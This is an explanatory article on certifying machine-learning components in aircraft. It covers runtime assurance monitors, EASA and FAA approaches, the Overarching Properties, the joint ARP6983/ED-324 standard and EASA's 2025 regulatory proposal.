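Since neither proofs nor explanations cover everything, Redman and colleagues also studied how to contain a model's errors in flight. In a runtime assurance architecture, the machine learning function computes a command, and a monitor checks whether the aircraft would remain within safe limits. A switch passes the command on if it would, and otherwise hands control to a conventional backup. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and backup under existing standards such as DO-178C, to a level that matches how severe a failure of the function would be.

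The monitor has to act early enough for the aircraft to recover within its limits. Suppose a faulty command makes an aircraft drift sideways at 3 metres per second, and detection, switching and recovery together take 4 seconds. The aircraft moves 12 metres in that time, so if it must stay within 30 metres of the centreline, the monitor has to trip at 18 metres. A slower backup would need a tighter limit, which would interrupt more flights that were in no danger.

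Independence matters as much as speed. Redman and colleagues call for suitable separation of sensors, interfaces, power and computing, and for trusted components to control the switch. If the monitor used the same camera as the runway detector, snow on the lens could make both fail. Copying the network onto three computers protects against a hardware fault, but all three copies will contain any error the network has learned. Training three different networks and letting them vote may help, but Redman and colleagues did not know how to ensure that the networks were independent enough. A system with several monitors also needs analysis to show that the monitors cannot trigger conflicting recoveries.

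The architecture works best when conventional avionics could perform the function and machine learning only makes it more accurate or efficient. It fails when a function is possible only with machine learning, because engineers cannot build a conventional check or backup. For such cases Redman and colleagues suggest a tightly coupled monitor, which compares data from inside the system with a reference model, a specification or earlier recordings. Checking each step before the next begins can slow the system, while checking in the background delays detection. Engineers must also know which internal data indicate danger, but for a neural network they often do not.

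Redman and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that must be right 93% of the time. A monitor can record each image and its label, but without the correct label it cannot detect errors during the flight. The researchers propose checking the consequence instead. If the classifier serves an autopilot, the monitor can use the aircraft's own position and the positions that other aircraft broadcast to check that it stays a safe distance from them. They acknowledge that this does not verify the learning. The check also misses objects that broadcast nothing, such as birds and small drones, which the camera may have been fitted to detect.

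### EASA's monitoring, recording and risk mitigation

Under EASA's monitoring objectives, the system must be able to check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain, in both range and distribution, and that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits. It must also estimate its confidence in each output and check that this is high enough. Crews need procedures for the resulting alerts, and they need timely warning of unsafe operating conditions. Redman and colleagues mention detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the monitor in their main architecture checks the aircraft's behaviour.

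The two approaches catch different errors. If snow is outside the approved conditions, an input monitor can reject an image of a snow-covered runway before the detector makes a mistake, but it will not catch a wrong answer on an image within those conditions. A confidence estimate might, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The AFE 87 monitor can catch an error from any source once it begins to endanger the aircraft, if trusted sensors can detect the danger.

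EASA also gives detailed guidance on recording, which AFE 87 raises mainly as a question about what investigators would need. EASA distinguishes three uses:

- The operator checks that the system remains safe in daily use.
- The manufacturer looks for deviations from expected behaviour, including inputs that drift away from the original assumptions.
- Investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs, outputs and crew interactions before an accident. For an airborne system, this requires a crashworthy memory.

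The third use is demanding for a camera-based system. Uncompressed colour video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and 30 frames per second takes up about 670 gigabytes an hour. Ordinary video compression would greatly reduce this, but it changes pixel values, so a model that is sensitive to small disturbances might respond differently when investigators replay the recording.

The two sources differ most on whether monitoring may replace learning assurance. Redman and colleagues describe runtime assurance as a way to safely operate components that are not sufficiently reliable or verified, and they allow the monitored function to have a lower development assurance level than the architecture around it. This makes monitoring a partial substitute, although they still want the network to go through their life cycle. They add that the backup must be sufficient for every anticipated scenario if the safety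 case depends on it.

EASA includes monitoring in its assurance objectives and treats risk mitigation as an extra layer. Once the other work is planned, the applicant decides whether gaps in learning assurance or explainability leave too much risk. If so, it can add an output monitor with a traditional backup or, where relevant, let the user switch the function off. The applicant may not use this layer to compensate for gaps in the safety assessment, information security or ethics objectives. EASA also rules out reducing the assurance level of items inside an AI/ML constituent, but its wording leaves open whether an independent backup elsewhere on the aircraft could justify a lower level for the whole constituent.

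A calculation supports EASA's caution. Suppose a network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one such command in 10,000. A dangerous command then gets through about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often if the result would be catastrophic. To meet the limit, the monitor could miss no more than one dangerous command in a million, unless the network issued them less often.

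## How compliance would be shown: assurance arguments, standards and rules

A developer who has prepared the data, trained the model and tested it still has to persuade an authority that the evidence is good enough. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) ends with 26 recommendations, many phrased as questions for an applicant to answer. EASA's concept papers set numbered objectives and, where practicable, add an anticipated means of compliance, a method EASA expects to accept as proof that the applicant has met the objective. An unmet objective gives the authority a more definite reason to withhold approval than a poor answer does, since the applicant has still answered the question.

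### The Overarching Properties

AFE 87 did point to a framework for judging the answers. In 2014 Mike DeWalt, then the FAA's chief scientific and technical adviser for aircraft software, proposed an assurance method that would not depend on the technology used. The FAA developed the idea into an initiative called the Overarching Properties. Instead of following a prescribed list of activities, the applicant demonstrates three properties:

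- Intent: the behaviour the developer has defined is correct and complete compared with the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

Suppose a runway detector is required to report the position of the nearest runway in view. At an airport with two parallel runways, the crew want the one that air traffic control has assigned them, which may be the farther one. A detector that always reports the nearest runway meets its requirements but still endangers the aircraft. The fault is in the intent, so testing against the requirements will not reveal it.

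Test results, generalisation bounds and robustness proofs all support correctness. A detector that misses freshly resurfaced runways is not correct, because airports resurface runways regularly and the developer should have foreseen this.

Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because its weights cannot be separated into required and surplus ones, as lines of code can. The applicant could instead argue that, whatever else the network has learned, it can only send a position to the landing guidance, and that a monitor rejects any position that would endanger the aircraft. The claim of innocuity would then depend on how reliably the monitor rejects those positions.

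RESSAC, a European research project that finished in late 2017, studied whether authorities could certify aircraft systems on the basis of these properties. Its researchers concluded that an assurance case might be the most effective way to do so. An assurance case is a structured argument that starts from a claim, such as "the detector is correct within its operational design domain", divides it into narrower claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim or its evidence, for instance by pointing out that a claim about snow is supported by images from only two airports.

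Redman and colleagues thought machine learning could be a great test case for the Overarching Properties. But they cautioned that the new framework may change how an applicant justifies the three properties without making them easier to establish. They also warned that industry "still lacks an accepted credible method to argue confidence claims", and that this gap might determine how quickly machine learning enters aircraft.

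A calculation illustrates the second reservation. Suppose an assurance case rests on five claims that must all hold, and the reviewers are 95% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the reviewers can be about 77% sure of the conclusion. If the claims can only fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same dataset, the figure is 95%, and if no two can fail together, it is 75%. The reviewers seldom know which situation applies, and the 95% is itself a judgement.

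### How EASA scales its objectives

EASA's list of objectives is closer to DO-178C, but it lacks DO-178C's long record of use. Some methods are also missing. EASA said in Issue 02 that it would complete the anticipated means of compliance using certification projects, industry standards and research such as MLEAP. An applicant may therefore know that it must state a generalisation bound before anyone has agreed on an acceptable way to calculate one.

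The AI level affects which objectives an application must meet, mainly because a system that advises a crew or acts with it raises questions that a simple display does not. The assurance level affects how thorough the evidence must be. DO-178C's requirements scale in a similar way, and at higher levels someone other than the developer must also check more of the work.

One system can be higher than another on one scale and lower on the other. For example, a diversion tool might be at Level 1B although its failure would have minor effects, while a runway display is at Level 1A although its failure would have major ones. The diversion tool has to explain its ranking to the crew, and the display needs no special explanation. But the display, at assurance level C, needs stronger evidence about its data, training and tests than the diversion tool, at level D.

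EASA applies the same proportionality principle to AI tools that engineers and other staff use on the ground. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggested that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this test, AFE 87's design aid, a learning algorithm that tunes a flight controller, might not need qualification, because engineers check the resulting controller by conventional means.

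EASA's initial guidance scales its requirements with criticality but excludes the most critical functions, those at levels A and B. It therefore does not cover a runway detector whose error could cause a fatal landing, however much evidence the applicant collects. The same network could qualify in a less critical role, such as cross-checking a conventional landing system, if the safety assessment supports a lower level.

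### The FAA starts with individual projects

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare EASA's approach with the FAA's in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a paper written for the European Rotorcraft Forum. The paper is undated, but the events it describes as upcoming place it in 2025. It cites AFE 87 as an early account of the problem but does not itself report on an AVSI project.

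One account describes EASA as working from the top down, writing general guidance before it approves applications, and the FAA as working from the bottom up, learning from applications before it writes general guidance. It dates the FAA's formal engagement to about 2022, which leaves out the earlier contributions of seven FAA employees to AFE 87. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains no detailed certification rules. It favours using existing processes where they are adequate, starting with low-criticality functions, and using models that do not learn in service.

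The main example comes from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude to the pilot, using a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose a function at level D. It gave the FAA a white paper that described the network and its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an Issue Paper, the FAA's document for settling unusual certification questions case by case.

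This shows that an authority and a manufacturer can agree on evidence for a neural network under existing rules, though agreeing on a method does not amount to approving a product. The function is also an easy case because Collins had a conventional algorithm for the same task, so its engineers could compute a reference answer for any test input. A runway detector has no such reference, so people have to supply the correct answers.

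Bezzecchi and colleagues list six characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to turn into requirements for the deployed model:

- precision, or how closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
- behaviour, both inside and outside the operational design domain;
- expected error when the model makes predictions;
- level of confidence, as a statistical measure of how good the output is;
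- sensitivity, or how much the output changes when the input is disturbed;
- completeness of the data across the valid inputs.

Sensitivity is close to AFE 87's definition of robustness for a model with a continuous output. The FAA's definition of unintended behaviour covers only outputs for inputs outside the operational design domain. If a runway detector has learned to look for tyre marks and misses a clean runway in clear weather, the FAA's scheme would treat the miss as an error within the domain. The measurements might then show a small loss of accuracy but not that the network had learned the wrong feature.

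### From AFE 87 to a joint standard

AVSI's *AFE 89* page describes a follow-on project planned for July 2020 to August 2021. The participants would select the attributes of machine learning that fit current assurance methods worst, look for ways to assure them, and test those ways on models built for one use case. The page still describes the project as "in development", with its cost undecided, and lists no results. AFE 87 became public only after AVSI's members had agreed to release it, so work on AFE 89 may have been done without a public report.

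Since then, AVSI's more visible role has been in standards. SAE International's G-34 committee and WG-114, a working group of the European standards body EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019. Members of AFE 87 helped promote the two groups, although the report misprints the European one as "Working Group 11". The joint committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), examined whether existing standards suit machine learning and what a new standard would need.

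According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both EASA and the FAA have endorsed the concerns in that document and in AFE 87. They give no source for this, and an agency can endorse a description of the problem without adopting a solution. Their claim is still the most direct statement connecting EASA with AFE 87.

The joint committee's membership provides firmer evidence. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists AVSI's David Redman, the first-listed author of AFE 87, as document editor. The secretary is Radoslaw Zakrzewski, apparently the "Radek Zakrzewski" who contributed to AFE 87 for Collins Aerospace. The two chairs come from Airbus and Thales, which both took part in the project. EASA expects to draw on the committee's work for its means of compliance, so ideas from AFE 87 could reach EASA's rules through the standard. However, the visible borrowing is from EASA's guidance into the draft standard, which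 uses EASA's W-shaped process, constituent and learning assurance. AFE 87 proposed none of these under those names.

The standard will be called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, sets out the scope of the first issue:

- It covers aircraft with and without crews, as well as air traffic management.
- It accepts only supervised learning that takes place before service.
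- It goes no higher than level C for airborne systems.
- It leaves out human factors and information security.

The standard adds a layer, the machine learning constituent, between the aircraft system, which ARP4754 still governs, and the software and hardware items, which DO-178C and DO-254 still govern. The new objectives apply to this constituent. It could contain several items, such as a network on its own processor and separate software to prepare the images, or form part of a single item, as a small network inside a larger flight management program would. The developer must also show that the implemented model still behaves like the trained one. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the developer cannot check this item by item and has to wait until the model is integrated into the wider system or software.

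The committee has struggled to finish ED-324. SAE's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, brought in about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee still aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A study of reinforcement learning and a collection of use cases are due by June 2027.

EASA worried that the draft would arrive too late to support the new European rules, and wanted it to keep covering air traffic management and the whole path from data to installed system. The FAA objected to the draft's emphasis on development processes and wanted more on evaluating the deployed model.

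The FAA has a point, since a careful process can still produce a poor model, and the aircraft uses the finished model. Measuring that model may be enough for a cruise-level adviser at level D, but where testing alone cannot establish a low enough failure rate, the argument has to rely more on evidence about data and training. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE described safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This overstates the case for measurement, because two detectors with the same error rate are not equally safe if one makes all its errors in the last seconds before touchdown.

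### EASA's proposal of November 2025

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. These requirements apply to aircraft only indirectly, through Article 108 of the Act, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules on AI safety components must take them into account. The NPA translates the requirements into detailed specifications for aviation.

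The proposal covers data-driven AI at Levels 1 and 2, with sections on AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, names Issue 02 as the basis of the work, and the proposal keeps much of that guidance. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in which EASA and several organisations discuss the proposal, EASA lists a defined operational domain, traceable data, independent datasets, explainability and monitoring in service. The proposal also keeps the ban on learning during operation and an initial limit on criticality.

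Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* matches the ethics objectives of Issue 02 to articles of the AI Act. Several objectives stay as they are, but the risk that people rely too much on a system moves from ethics to human factors. This is sensible for a cockpit, where overreliance is as much a problem of display design and training as of ethics.

The first NPA is a general framework, and a second NPA will connect it to the rules for each part of aviation. The terms of reference list seventeen regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, including those for initial airworthiness, air operations, drones, air traffic controllers' licences and aerodromes. An aircraft manufacturer will need the second NPA to see exactly how the new specifications fit into an application for certification.

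Comments on the first NPA closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second NPA. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) had given 2026 as the date for the second NPA.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, raised the most substantial objections in the Halldale article. It wants human operators to remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that could appear to give AI even limited operational authority. This conflicts with Level 2B, where the AI has part of the authority. The association also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their processing. A strict reading of this position would exclude most neural networks from safety-critical use, whereas EASA allows additional risk mitigation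 where explanations are insufficient.

The association also wants manufacturers to use data from pilots only with the pilots' collective consent, and only within the scope of the originally certified system. If this ruled out retraining a model on the ground with data from service, developers would lose one of the best sources of data on rare conditions.

In the article, EASA answers some of this in general terms. It describes the limits on criticality and continuous learning as deliberate, and explainability as a way for operators to understand a system's limitations and step in when necessary. It does not address the pilots' demands on data, and its remarks do not replace its formal responses to the comments.

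### One approval or two

A manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic needs approval from both authorities. The positions in the table have much in common.

| | EASA | FAA | ARP6983/ED-324 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | General objectives, now becoming rules | Agreements on individual projects | Industry standard |
| First applications | No items at level A or B | Low criticality, such as level D | Up to level C |
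| Learning in service | Not accepted | Not in initial approvals | Not covered |
| Main emphasis | Data, learning process and resulting model | Measured properties of the deployed model | Development process |

Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that both authorities formally accept the joint standard, as both did with DO-178C. Until it is ready, they suggest joint pilot projects, more published guidance on common uses, and wider use of the US–EU aviation safety agreement, under which each side can accept the other's certification findings. They warn that if the two sides cannot agree, duplicated work could make machine learning too expensive to install. All three authors work for companies that would bear this cost, but the argument is plausible for a small advisory function, because a second approval could cost more than the function is worth.

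In June 2026, the FAA and EASA promised closer contact, including regular leadership reviews of certification pathways and flight deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). These reviews may help, but they do not settle how much weight to give to the process and how much to the finished model.

In the meantime, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise manufacturers to develop components that can meet whichever requirement is stricter, EASA's or the FAA's. In practice this favours planning for EASA from the start. Its tests of the inference model would produce much of the evidence that the FAA wants, such as error rates and sensitivity to disturbed inputs. A company that planned only for the FAA's measurements might not record where its images came from or why it rejected other models, and it may be unable to reconstruct those records after training.
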